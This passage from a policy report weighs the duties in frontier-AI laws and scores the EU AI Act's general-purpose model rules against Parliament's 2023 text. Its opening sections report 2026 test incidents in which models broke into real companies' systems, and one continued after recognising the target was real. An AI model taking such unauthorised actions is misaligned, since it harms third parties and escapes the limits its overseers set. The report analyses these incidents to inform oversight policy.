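Meta confirmed on August 5 that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a test (Gold 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes the tests as routine pre-deployment work and says the model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

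At least some of these incidents involved unreleased models. The January one involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is dated February. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that another involved an internal research model that the company didn't plan to release. Anthropic doesn't say whether the other two models had been released when their tests ran.

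The incidents are good evidence that harm can start before release, but weak evidence of how often it does. They all happened in tests run by one firm, Irregular, whose chief executive blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. An analyst should therefore treat them as closer to one failure than to several independent ones. Separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute are more informative because the institute gave the models internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Models took unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system*.

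The companies searched the records of their own tests, so they found harm that began in tests. Those records don't cover criminal misuse of released models, so the search can't show that misuse is the smaller problem.

The incidents are also better evidence of the stage at which harm can start than of its cause. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, since the models had been told that they were in a simulation. That is a fair reading of most of the runs, but it is the company's own, and one of its models carried on after recognising that its target was real. The damage was also far short of the catastrophes that frontier-model laws describe. In the worst of Anthropic's first three cases, the model obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data.

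### Testing duties tied to release

A duty that falls due at release would have done nothing about the January incident while it was happening, and it would never apply to a model the company keeps for research. To cover this threat, a legislature has to start the duty earlier, for example before the first internal use. Uuk and colleagues' list of measures already includes a risk assessment before training begins.

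Testing before release is still useful. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what the models did in the 2026 incidents, and companies know which safeguards to build partly because they run tests like these. A legislature that dropped the testing duty because of those incidents would weaken the defence against misuse without reducing the risk inside the developer.

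The incidents suggest that testing carries its own risk. Testers switch off some safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities, then give it a hacking task. A law that requires more tests, or tests by outside firms, increases the number of places where this happens. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. A testing duty without a containment rule could therefore reduce risk less than it appears to, and under some assumptions could add risk inside the developer.

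### Two weight profiles

A weight profile is a full set of weights derived from one threat model. The estimates for Europe, California and New York all use the two profiles below. The weights in these profiles are illustrative assumptions and did not come from an expert panel.

| Duty | Misuse after release | Harm inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Independent audit | 0.20 | 0.20 |
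| Incident reporting | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Security and internal-use controls | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Whistleblowing and disclosure | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Testing gets the largest weight against misuse because it is the only duty that acts directly on the decision to release. Its weight is no higher than 0.35 because the biggest developers already test their models, so the law reduces risk by less than testing does. Against threats that arise inside the developer, testing still gets 0.10, because the results help the company decide how tightly to control the tested model afterwards and the next one from the start. That weight would be much higher if the law required testing before internal use.

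Audits get a weight of 0.20 in both profiles, but for different work. Against misuse, an auditor mostly checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, so an audit is worth less than the testing itself. Against threats inside the developer, the auditor has to examine isolation and monitoring, which takes much more access. Anthropic's voluntary arrangements with METR show how much that access can vary. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which discloses that it was based only on the company's internal risk report and that Anthropic had the right to veto it, though Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The same month, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026), the company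 gave METR researchers the same level of access to its systems as employees. A review of documents alone can still be useful. METR (2026) found several weak points in the reasoning of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The 0.20 assumes an auditor who can see the internal systems, so a clause that guarantees only a summary should get a lower strength score.

Incident reporting gets 0.15 against misuse, a compromise between cyberattacks, where it helps a lot, and biological attacks, where it helps little. It gets 0.25 against risks inside the developer because outsiders can't see what happens there and because several companies may share one fault. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Irregular told four developers about the problem in late July and that they then disclosed it separately, with Google last. According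 to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google thought it didn't need to tell the public because the models hadn't damaged the three companies. If someone had reported the January incident in January, the tests in April and May might have gone differently. But nobody at Anthropic noticed that incident until August. The weight stops at 0.25 mainly because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, even if the law requires reporting.

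When the assumed threat arises inside the developer, security and internal-use controls get the largest weight, 0.35, because they are the only duty that limits what a model can reach while the company is still working on it. Against misuse, only the security controls count. In the earlier fault tree, theft had a probability of 0.04 and an ordinary release that went wrong had a probability of 0.12, so theft made up about a quarter of the total. No security rule stops every theft, so a weight of 0.15 against misuse seems about right.

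Whistleblowing and disclosure get a weight of 0.15 against misuse because employees can reveal a skipped test that the auditor missed, and published documents let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it released. Their weight of 0.10 for threats inside the developer is the easiest one here to dispute. Employees are often the only people who know how a company uses an unreleased model, which argues for a higher weight. But documents published at release reveal little about unreleased models, and staff can't report an incident that none of them has noticed. There is a reasonable case for moving 0.05 from incident reporting to whistleblowing.

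There is no separate profile for theft or racing. A theft profile would put most of its weight on security and very little on testing, so for most amendments it would lead to the same conclusion as the profile for harm inside the developer. The exception is an amendment that deletes only half of the security and internal-use duty, because the protection of model files matters most for theft and the rules on internal use matter most for harm inside the developer. The analyst has to show that difference by giving the amendment a separate strength score for each threat.

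Racing affects the weights mostly through the coverage factor c and the enforcement factor e. A common minimum works only if the law covers every serious competitor and the regulator enforces it against all of them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the breaches by calling for the whole industry to slow down. He may have done so because a company that acts alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

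### How much the profile changes the result

If an amendment deletes one duty and changes nothing else, the retained value R is 1 minus that duty's weight. The figures follow from the illustrative weights.

| Deleted duty | R, misuse after release | R, harm inside the developer | R, even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 65% | 90% | 77.5% |
| Independent audit | 80% | 80% | 80% |
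| Incident reporting | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| Security and internal-use controls | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| Whistleblowing and disclosure | 85% | 90% | 87.5% |

Deleting the testing duty removes 35% of the law's value in the first column and 10% in the second. Someone worried about bioterrorists would call that amendment a disaster, while someone worried about what models do in the laboratory would call it tolerable, even if they agreed on every fact about the text.

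The strength scores and the coverage factor c can also depend on the threat. An amendment that limits a law to released models leaves the law's duties unchanged. It doesn't affect c for misuse, but it reduces c to nearly zero for harm inside the developer, because most of that danger arises before release or from models that are never released.

### Combining the profiles

An analyst who takes both threats seriously can average the two results:

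R = q × R(misuse) + (1 − q) × R(inside)

The weights in each profile are shares of the risk that the law could remove, so q has to be misuse's share of that removable risk. Suppose, for illustration, that over the life of the law misuse has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and the original text would cut that by 30%. Harm inside the developer has a 2% chance, and the text would cut that by 60%. Each cut is 1.2 percentage points, so q is 0.5 and the law without its testing duty keeps 77.5%. Using the raw probabilities instead would be slightly wrong, because it would set q to two-thirds and give 73%.

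The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives a rough starting point for q. Its experts expected practical mitigations to lower the chance of catastrophe by about nine percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks and eight for misalignment, which makes q about 0.53 and R about 77%. These categories match the two profiles only loosely, since a misaligned model can also do harm after release. The study also describes its probabilities as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

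The meaning of the average depends on why there are two profiles. If both threats exist side by side, the average accounts for both, and 77.5% is the best single estimate of how much the law still does. If the analyst thinks only one of the threats is real but doesn't know which, 77.5% is an expected value, and the true figure is either 65% or 90%. If the profiles reflect a disagreement between two groups of experts, the average matches neither group's view.

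In the last column of the table, which mixes the two profiles evenly, deleting the testing duty and deleting the security duty look almost equally bad, at 77.5% and 75%. Yet under one profile deleting testing removes more than twice as much weight as deleting security, and under the other it removes less than a third as much. Testing is the heavier duty when q is above 5/9, or about 56%, and security is heavier below that. A reader who sees only the average can't tell that a small change in q would reverse the advice, so an estimate should show the result for each profile first, then the mixture with its q.

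### Does the choice of threat decide the answer?

A sceptic will say that the analyst can get almost any result by picking the threat. A campaigner who wants to show that a legislature gutted a bill by deleting its testing duty can assume the threat is misuse, and a company that wanted the duty gone can assume it is harm inside the laboratory. The numbers then make a predetermined conclusion look precise.

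This objection has some merit, and it is the best reason to fix the profiles before reading the amendments, as this report does for all the later cases. But leaving out the threat model still means choosing weights. A plain count gives each of these five duties a weight of 0.20, which hardly anyone would defend as a view of where harm comes from. If a campaigner gives testing a weight of 0.35, an opponent can ask why, and they can then argue about questions that evidence can help answer, such as how often harm begins before release. The 2026 incidents should shift both their views a little.

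The choice of profile also matters less than the sceptic suggests for some kinds of dilution. Deleting the audit duty gives 80% under both profiles. Halving the enforcement factor for every duty halves R whatever the weights are, so the two camps will get nearly the same result for a bill that loses most of its value through weaker penalties.

Even where the profiles agree, both could be wrong, because harm may come by a route that neither describes. For that reason, both probably undervalue whistleblowing and incident reporting.

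## Checking how far the choice of weights changes the result

No expert panel has reviewed any of the ten numbers in the two weight profiles. Giving every duty the same weight would be simpler, and there is good evidence from psychology that equal weights often do about as well as carefully chosen ones.

### The case for equal weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, compares several ways of combining the same facts into a prediction. The table covers two of the five studies it summarises. One was about predicting how professors at Oregon would later rate graduate students, and the other was about predicting Illinois students' first-year grades. The figures are correlations between the predictions and the actual outcomes, so 1 would be a perfect prediction.

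| Method | Ratings at Oregon | Grades at Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Weights inferred from the judges' own decisions | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Random weights with the right sign | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Weights fitted to other students' data | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Weights fitted to a small sample can predict less accurately than equal weights because they also fit the sample's random variation. Fitted weights need roughly 15 to 20 cases per factor to predict better than equal weights. The exact weights also matter less than people expect. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

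Nobody has data on AI catastrophes to fit a law's weights to, and the weights inferred from judges did worse than equal weights in all five studies. Those judges rated whole cases, so a panel that considers each duty separately might do better, but Dawes gives no evidence that it would.

The result depends on picking the right factors, putting them on a common scale and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the outcome. The direction of each factor's effect must stay the same whatever the values of the others, and the factors must not be strongly negatively correlated once they are scored so that higher values raise the outcome. Dawes defends the method mainly for comparing options, such as students applying for admission, and not for measuring how good each option is.

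### Why deleted provisions are a harder case

Enforcement multiplies the effect of the duties, but equal weights can still correlate well with the true values when factors multiply. In one of the five studies, the true values came from a formula that multiplied pairs of factors, and an equally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.97 with them. However, a high correlation doesn't show that the sizes are right, and the retained value R is meant to be a size. Suppose an analyst treats five duties, the definitions and the enforcement powers as seven equal items, and an amendment removes the enforcement powers. Only willing companies then comply, and the enforcement factor e drops from 1 to 0.2 (an illustrative figure). Equal weights give an R of 86%, while the working formula gives 20%.

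A different problem arises when an amendment deletes a duty that another provision depends on. With equal weights, an audit clause still gets full credit after the tests it was meant to check are deleted, or the independence rules without which it can do harm. In an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes acknowledges that models of this kind ignore interactions that reverse a factor's effect.

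Finally, equal weights may be wrong even on average, because legislators don't delete clauses at random. Companies push hardest against particular duties, and sponsors give up one duty to save another. If legislators deleted k of n duties by lot, each duty would have a k/n chance of being deleted, so the expected loss would be k/n of the total weight whatever the true weights were, and equal weights would be right on average.

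McClelland (1978) argues in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* that equal weights do worst on trade-offs like these. People quickly discard any option that is worse on every factor, so the options they seriously argue about are better on one factor and worse on another, which makes the factors negatively correlated. In one of his calculations, where two factors have a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equally weighted scores explain only 12% of the variation in the true scores.

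He also cites a car-rating scheme with 24 models and 11 attributes. With equal weights, the top-ranked car scored only 59 points on the motoring club's own weights, while the best car scored 68. When the attributes were ranked by importance and the ranks were used as weights, the best car came first. So an analyst who can defend only an order of importance should still use that order to set the weights.

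### Checking one verdict

Suppose a legislature is choosing between two amendments to a law that contains the five duties in the profiles, and the threat is misuse after release. The testing amendment deletes the testing duty. The audit amendment deletes the audit duty and halves the strength of incident reporting. Under the misuse profile, R is 65% after the testing amendment and 72.5% after the audit amendment, so the testing amendment looks worse. These numbers are illustrative. An analyst can test this ranking in five steps.

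1. Give every duty a weight of 0.20.
2. Replace the weights with ranks. Testing gets 5 points, audits get 4, and the three tied duties get 2 each, out of 15.
3. Draw thousands of random sets of weights that each sum to 1, and calculate both values of R for every set.
4. Use the lowest and highest weight for testing that the experts consider plausible, here 0.25 and 0.45, and scale the other weights to fit.
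5. Find the weight at which the verdict flips.

| Weights | R, testing amendment | R, audit amendment | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse profile | 65% | 72.5% | Testing amendment |
| Equal | 80% | 70% | Audit amendment |
| Ranks | 67% | 67% | Neither |
| Random, on average | 80% | 70% | Audit amendment, in 71% of draws |
| Testing at 0.25 | 75% | 68% | Audit amendment |
| Testing at 0.45 | 55% | 77% | Testing amendment |

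The flip point explains the pattern. Let w be the weight of testing, and let the other four duties keep their proportions. The testing amendment loses w. The audit amendment loses 0.20 + 0.075 of the 0.65 that the other duties hold, which is 42% of whatever weight testing doesn't have. The losses are equal when

w = 0.42 × (1 − w), so w = 0.42 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 0.30

The profile has testing at 0.35, so moving six points of weight to the other duties is enough to reverse the verdict. The analyst shouldn't announce that the testing amendment is worse. The defensible claim is that it is worse if testing deserves more than about 0.30 of the weight, which tells the two sides what to argue about. (Under the profile for harm inside the developer, the audit amendment is clearly worse, at 67.5% against 90%.)

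Results from random weights need careful reading, because drawing weights at random counts silly opinions as much as sensible ones. If the analyst keeps only the draws in which testing is the heaviest duty, the testing amendment is worse in 75% of them, compared with 29% of all draws. If audits must also come second, the share falls to 47%, because the audit amendment then deletes a heavier duty. Which amendment is worse is therefore a close call, even among people who agree on the order of importance.

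Other verdicts hardly depend on the weights. If an amendment deletes only the audit duty and weakens enforcement, R is 0.8 × e under both profiles and under equal weights. A critic's claim that less than half of the protection survives is then true if e is below 0.625, so a panel checking it should focus on how prosecutors will behave.

McClelland calculated flip points for a choice Denver faced in the 1970s. Its police wanted a new handgun bullet that would stop attackers better, and opponents feared that it would cause worse injuries. Ballistics experts rated 80 bullets, but only three could rank first, whatever the weights. The least harmful bullet ranks first if stopping power has less than 0.33 of the weight, the most powerful ranks first above 0.54, and a compromise ranks first in between. With equal weights on stopping power and injury, the compromise ranks first, but a small change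 in the weights, to 0.55 on stopping power, would put the most powerful bullet first.

Even "equal weights" is ambiguous here. According to Dawes, the policymakers had three criteria, and the experts' ratings on two of them, serious injury and danger to bystanders, were nearly the same. Counting those two as one criterion would give stopping power half the weight, but equal weights on all three give it about a third, which is very close to the other point at which the result changes.

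### Random weights in the OECD's index

The OECD uses random weights to check its index of how far national rules restrict competition. Vitale, Bitetti and colleagues (2020) explain in *The 2018 Edition of the OECD PMR Indicators and Database* that the index uses equal weights because nobody knows how much each kind of rule matters. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and calculated the range that held 90% of each country's results. Of the 35 OECD countries covered, seven were clearly better than average and four clearly worse. The other 24 were so close together that the team says their order has no real significance.

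Vitale and colleagues conclude that the choice of weights has a limited effect on the overall result, but two things make this less reassuring for AI laws. Countries that did well on one half of the index tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68, and weights matter least when scores are correlated. The team also left the last step, averaging the two halves, out of the random draws because including it would have produced very wide ranges.

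Random weights also give a wide range for a law with five duties. If an amendment deletes one duty, 90% of random draws give that duty a weight between about 0.02 and 0.39, so R ranges from 61% to 98%. An analyst with nothing better than random weights can conclude only that the amendment could be trivial or serious.

### Two current scoring frameworks

SaferAI, whose risk models appeared earlier, also grades AI companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be, and gave the four groups of criteria equal weight. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

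The group scores are public, so anyone can calculate which weights would change the ranking. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%, mostly because of its governance score. OpenAI would lead if the weight on governance fell from 25% to below about 19% and the other three groups shared the rest evenly. Meta leads Google DeepMind by 21% to 20%, but that order reverses if measures to treat risks get more than about 32% of the weight. More importantly, no company reached 50% in any group, so no choice of group weights can bring a company's total to 50%.

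Stelling and colleagues state three limits. First, they graded documents, so a company may do more than it has published or break its promises. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its framework had promised. Second, they checked only whether a commitment exists, so a company could score well with a danger threshold that is far too high. Third, scoring takes judgment, which is why they published a reason for each of their 780 scores. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

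A newer proposal, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), has stricter rules about weights. It sets out 25 criteria in five categories for scoring a country's AI policies from 1 to 5. By default, each category counts for 20%, split equally among its criteria. Evaluators may use other weights only if they declare them before scoring starts and justify them by the research question, and they must report the default result too. They must also fix the list of laws and documents in advance, so that nobody can add one later to improve a weak score.

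These rules make it harder to tune the result, but they don't make the default sensible. Enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, so it gets a sixth of 20%, or 3.3%. Privacy is one of four criteria in another category, so it gets 5%. If a country's enforceability score fell from 5 to 1, its total would drop by only 0.13 points. Prabhakar and colleagues call equal weighting a transparent baseline, not a claim that every question matters equally. They say the total isn't a causal estimate, and a strong score doesn't show that anyone enforces the policy, that companies comply or that anyone is safer. They haven't yet applied the framework to complete sets of national policies, so its sensitivity to the weights is untested.

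### False precision and motivated weights

An R of 72.5% is less precise than it looks because it depends on weights chosen only to the nearest 0.05. Prabhakar and colleagues warn against interpreting small differences until evaluators have shown that they agree and someone has tried other weights. The same rule would help here. If two texts' R values differ by less than the range that plausible weights produce, the analyst should call the texts indistinguishable.

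A more serious problem is that people who estimate a law's losses often want a particular answer, and they can choose weights that produce it, just as they can choose the threat. If a bill has lost its testing duty, its sponsor can give testing a weight of 0.10 and say that 90% of the protection survives, while a critic can give it 0.50 and say that half is gone.

Equal weights don't prevent this because, as with counting clauses, the result depends on how the duties are divided. The sponsor can raise the share that survives from 80% to 86% by splitting two of the four surviving duties in half.

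The best protection against choosing weights to suit a conclusion is to fix them, and the list of duties, before the final text is known. A group that follows a bill could publish both when the bill is introduced, with a low and a high value for each weight and a sentence or two explaining why. It would also need a rule for duties the legislature adds later, such as asking the original panel to weight them on the assumption that the original duties are in force. Outsiders could then challenge the reasons before anyone knew which side the weights would help.

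If a law has already passed, an analyst can't set the weights before the outcome is known. The analyst can still apply one set of weights to several laws, since weights chosen to make one bill look good are unlikely to do the same for all of them. Different people can also set the weights and do the scoring. In Denver, policymakers said what a bullet should achieve, and ballistics experts who had no say over the weights rated the bullets. For a law, one group could weight the duties from the baseline text alone, and lawyers who haven't seen the weights could score how much of each duty survives.

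The published result should include the equal-weight figure, the range and the flip point. The testing amendment above would be reported as 80% under equal weights, with a range of 55% to 75%, and the audit amendment as 70%, with a range of 68% to 77%. The flip point is a testing weight of about 0.30, and the testing amendment is worse only above that weight.

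## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, from Parliament position to final text

On June 14, 2023, the European Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament's official record of the vote. One amendment added Article 28b on "foundation models", models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. It set seven duties for providers of all foundation models and three more for generative AI only, which produces content such as text or images. The final Act, adopted in 2024, calls foundation models general-purpose AI models and requires far less of most of them.

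How much was lost depends on the baseline. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so all of the final Act's rules for them are gains by that measure. The Council's position covered general-purpose systems but left the details to later Commission acts. Only the Parliament's position put duties on the models directly in the law, so its text is the most useful baseline for measuring what the negotiations changed.

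### The two texts side by side

The final Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. All providers have documentation and copyright duties, but only providers of models with "systemic risk" have safety duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also add models below that threshold. The table compares the full text of the European Parliament's amendments, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), with the enacted Regulation 2024/1689.

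| Duty | Parliament, for every foundation model | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk mitigation | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, upper tier only | Narrowed |
| Evaluation | Test throughout development, with methods "such as" the involvement of independent experts | Evaluate by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, upper tier only | Sharpened for fewer models; independent experts dropped |
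| Data governance | Use only datasets under suitable controls, with checks for bias | Describe any such checks in the documentation | Dropped as a duty |
| Energy | Design the model to use less energy, and make its use measurable | State the known or estimated consumption in the documentation | Dropped as a design duty |
| Documentation | Write technical documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model | The same, with the contents listed in annexes | Kept, with an open-source exemption |
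| Quality management | Run a system that ensures compliance | Nothing | Dropped |
| Registration | Enter the model in a public database, with its known risks and test results | Notify the Commission, upper tier only | Narrowed |
| Incident reporting | Nothing for models; 72 hours for "high-risk" AI systems | Report serious incidents "without undue delay", upper tier only | Added |
| Cybersecurity | Design the model for an appropriate level | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure, upper tier only | Sharpened for fewer models |
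| Copyright summary | Summarise copyrighted training data, generative models only | Summarise all training content, both tiers, and adopt a copyright policy | Widened |

The lower tier still covers many models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes a recital under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. Many small developers have models of that size. But free open-source models in the lower tier are exempt from both documentation duties, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' chart *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The Parliament's position had applied the same rules to open-source models as to all others.

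The Parliament's text was weaker in places than a list of its duties suggests. It named independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, so a company could have argued that other methods were enough. It let providers release models with risks they couldn't mitigate, as long as they documented those risks. The duty to reduce energy use would not have applied until European standards existed. Nobody would have had to report an incident involving a foundation model unless the model was part of a high-risk system.

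The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires adversarial testing but doesn't mention outside testers. A recital adds external testing "as appropriate", but recitals aren't binding. The Parliament's position also made compliance a condition of putting a model on the market, and the final Article 55 does not. The definition of a general-purpose model in the European Union's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* leaves out models used for research or development before they reach the market, so a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory is probably outside the rules.

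By clause count, 60% of the duties in Article 28b survive for the upper tier, which covers the largest models, and 30% survive for other models. The six of ten that survive in some form for the upper tier are risk mitigation, evaluation, documentation, registration, the copyright summary, and the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, which moved to the providers of finished systems. Only documentation, the copyright summary and the AI disclosure duty survive for other models.

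### How the negotiators got to two tiers

Companies objected to the Parliament's text soon after the vote. In September, Microsoft's *Trilogue recommendations* (2023) asked the negotiators to reconsider the "mandatory involvement of independent experts". Microsoft said it had already committed to arrange for outside auditors to access its new, highly capable models. It argued that requiring outside experts for all foundation models was disproportionate, that the auditing market lacked expertise, and that it was unclear who would qualify as an expert.

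Microsoft's first objection no longer held once the negotiators had created an upper tier, because they could have required independent experts only for models in that tier. They didn't, and the published texts don't show whether Microsoft's request was the reason. The objection about expertise was stronger, since few organisations can test a frontier model even now. A legislature could have answered it by delaying the requirement for a few years.

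The larger threat to Article 28b came from governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models themselves. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI instead, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" of the models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a young developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with the American companies.

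Spain, which held the Council's presidency, then had to find a text that the three governments and the Parliament could both accept. Its draft of November 28 is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency assured the other governments that the draft contained "only very limited obligations". The draft already had the two tiers and the codes of practice, in which companies and officials would later set out the details. The last round of talks, which ended on December 8, changed the rules for large models a good deal.

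| Point | Draft of November 28, 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of high capability | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations |
| Model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Upper tier only, with adversarial testing |
| Where systemic risk may come from | Placing on the market, putting into service, use | Development, placing on the market, use |
| What systemic risk may harm | Products, capital, services, society, national security, public policy, public health | Also fundamental rights |
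| Effect of following a code | Presumption that the company complies, once the Commission approves the code | A way to demonstrate compliance until a European standard exists |

The lower threshold mattered at the time because the presumption in the November draft would have covered no publicly known model in 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and no publicly known model had reached 10^26. The draft also placed models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union in the upper tier. Four of the five changes made the rules for large models stricter. The fifth removed the evaluation duty for ordinary models.

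The three governments got their codes and light requirements for the lower tier of models, but they did not get a regime free of penalties. The Parliament got binding safety duties for the models most likely to contribute to a catastrophe, but gave up nearly everything Article 28b would have required of other models.

### Who enforces the rules

Under the Parliament's text, each member state would have named one national supervisory authority. If a case involved several states, the authority "where the infringement took place" would have led it. That rule is nearly useless for a model trained in California and available in all 27 countries at once. The maximum fine for breaking Article 28b would have been €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A new European AI Office would have monitored foundation models and held a "regular dialogue" with their developers, but couldn't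 have fined them.

The final text gives the Commission sole power over general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million, up from €600 million under Parliament's position.

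Centralizing enforcement is a gain because one well-staffed office can learn how frontier models work more easily than 27 authorities competing for the same few specialists. The Parliament's arrangement also has a case in its favor. Its AI Office would have been independent, and national authorities would have had the ordinary powers of product regulators, including taking a product off the market. The Commission, which enforces the final rules, also negotiates trade deals and runs industrial policy, so a foreign government that wants leniency for its companies has something to offer in return.

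Stephenson Harwood's *EU* (2024), a law firm's briefing, explains that the duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but that the Commission could not impose fines until a year later, on August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In early October 2026 the Commission had held the power to fine for two months. Imposing a fine takes longer than that, because the Commission has to gather evidence, send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. An estimate of the enforcement factor e therefore has to rest on what the law allows, since there is hardly any enforcement practice to judge.

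The 2026 amending regulation probably makes little difference here. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, mainly to postpone the duties on high-risk systems. The proposal did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55 or the fines in Article 101, though it extended the AI Office's supervision to systems that a company builds on its own model. The estimate below assumes that the adopted regulation did the same.

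### Scoring both texts for catastrophic risk

The working formula multiplies coverage c, enforcement e and the weighted sum of the strength scores. In earlier examples, full strength meant the clause as written in the baseline text. Here the final text has a duty that the baseline lacked, so full strength means a specific duty that leaves the company little discretion, and this standard applies to both texts. The retained value R can therefore rise above 1, which would mean that the final text reduces risk more than the baseline would have. All the scores are illustrative assumptions.

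| Duty | Parliament | Final | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 0.6 | 0.7 | The Parliament required testing before release but named no method. The final text names adversarial testing and the state of the art, but sets no deadline before release. |
| Independent audit | 0.3 | 0.1 | The Parliament gave independent experts as an example. The final text mentions external testing only in a recital. |
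| Incident reporting | 0.1 | 0.6 | The Parliament covered only high-risk systems that contain a model. The final text covers the model, but only once an incident has done harm. |
| Security and internal-use controls | 0.3 | 0.7 for misuse, 0.4 for harm inside | The final text protects the model's files against theft, but sets no limits on what a model may reach inside the company. |
| Whistleblowing and disclosure | 0.7 | 0.5 | Both texts extend the Union's whistleblower protection. The Parliament would also have published known risks and test results. |

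The incident score of 0.6 takes account of how the Act defines a "serious incident". The incident must have led to harm, so near misses don't count, as in California. But the harm can be serious damage to property or the environment, so a costly break-in that injures nobody could qualify.

For misuse after release, coverage (c) comes from the table of invented companies in the section on thresholds. The Parliament's text would cover every company in the table, which gives a c of 0.94, while a threshold of 10^25 operations gives 0.90. For harm inside the developer, c is 0.60 for both texts, because the companies whose internal models could do the most damage are all far above the threshold. It is no higher because both texts are tied to the market and so miss much of the risk from models that are never released. For the reasons given above, e is 0.40 for the Parliament's text and 0.50 for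 the final one.

| | Misuse after release | Harm inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted strength, Parliament | 0.435 | 0.32 |
| Weighted strength, final | 0.535 | 0.43 |
| Value V, Parliament | 0.164 | 0.077 |
| Value V, final | 0.241 | 0.129 |
| R | about 1.5 | about 1.7 |
| R with equal weights | about 1.6 | about 1.4 |
| Lowest and highest R | 0.7 to 2.1 | 0.8 to 2.5 |

On these assumptions, the final text reduces catastrophic risk about one and a half times as much as the Parliament's text would have, even though at most 60% of the duties survive by a count of clauses. The highest and lowest estimates come from moving the most disputable scores in the same direction at once. For the final text, e ranges from 0.35 to 0.60 and the score for testing from 0.5 to 0.8. The Parliament's score for audits ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, depending on how a court would have read "such as". Coverage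 for misuse ranges from 0.75 to 0.92. For harm inside the developer, the final text's score for security and internal-use controls ranges from 0.2 to 0.5.

The result depends mainly on two judgments, the first of which is how well the Commission will enforce the rules. If it achieves less than about 85% of what the national authorities would have achieved, the final text reduces the risk of misuse less than Parliament's position would have. For harm inside the developer, the threshold is about 75%. Someone who expects the US government to persuade the Commission not to pursue any serious case should conclude that the negotiations weakened the law.

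The second is about incident reporting, which accounts for nearly all of the gain from the duties themselves. Without it, and before accounting for coverage and enforcement, the final text's duties are worth 1.06 times the Parliament's against misuse and 0.95 times against harm inside the developer. So the cybersecurity duty and the sharper testing duty roughly make up for the loss of independent experts and public registration. If the serious incidents that matter most turn out to be near misses, the reporting duty is worth much less than 0.6.

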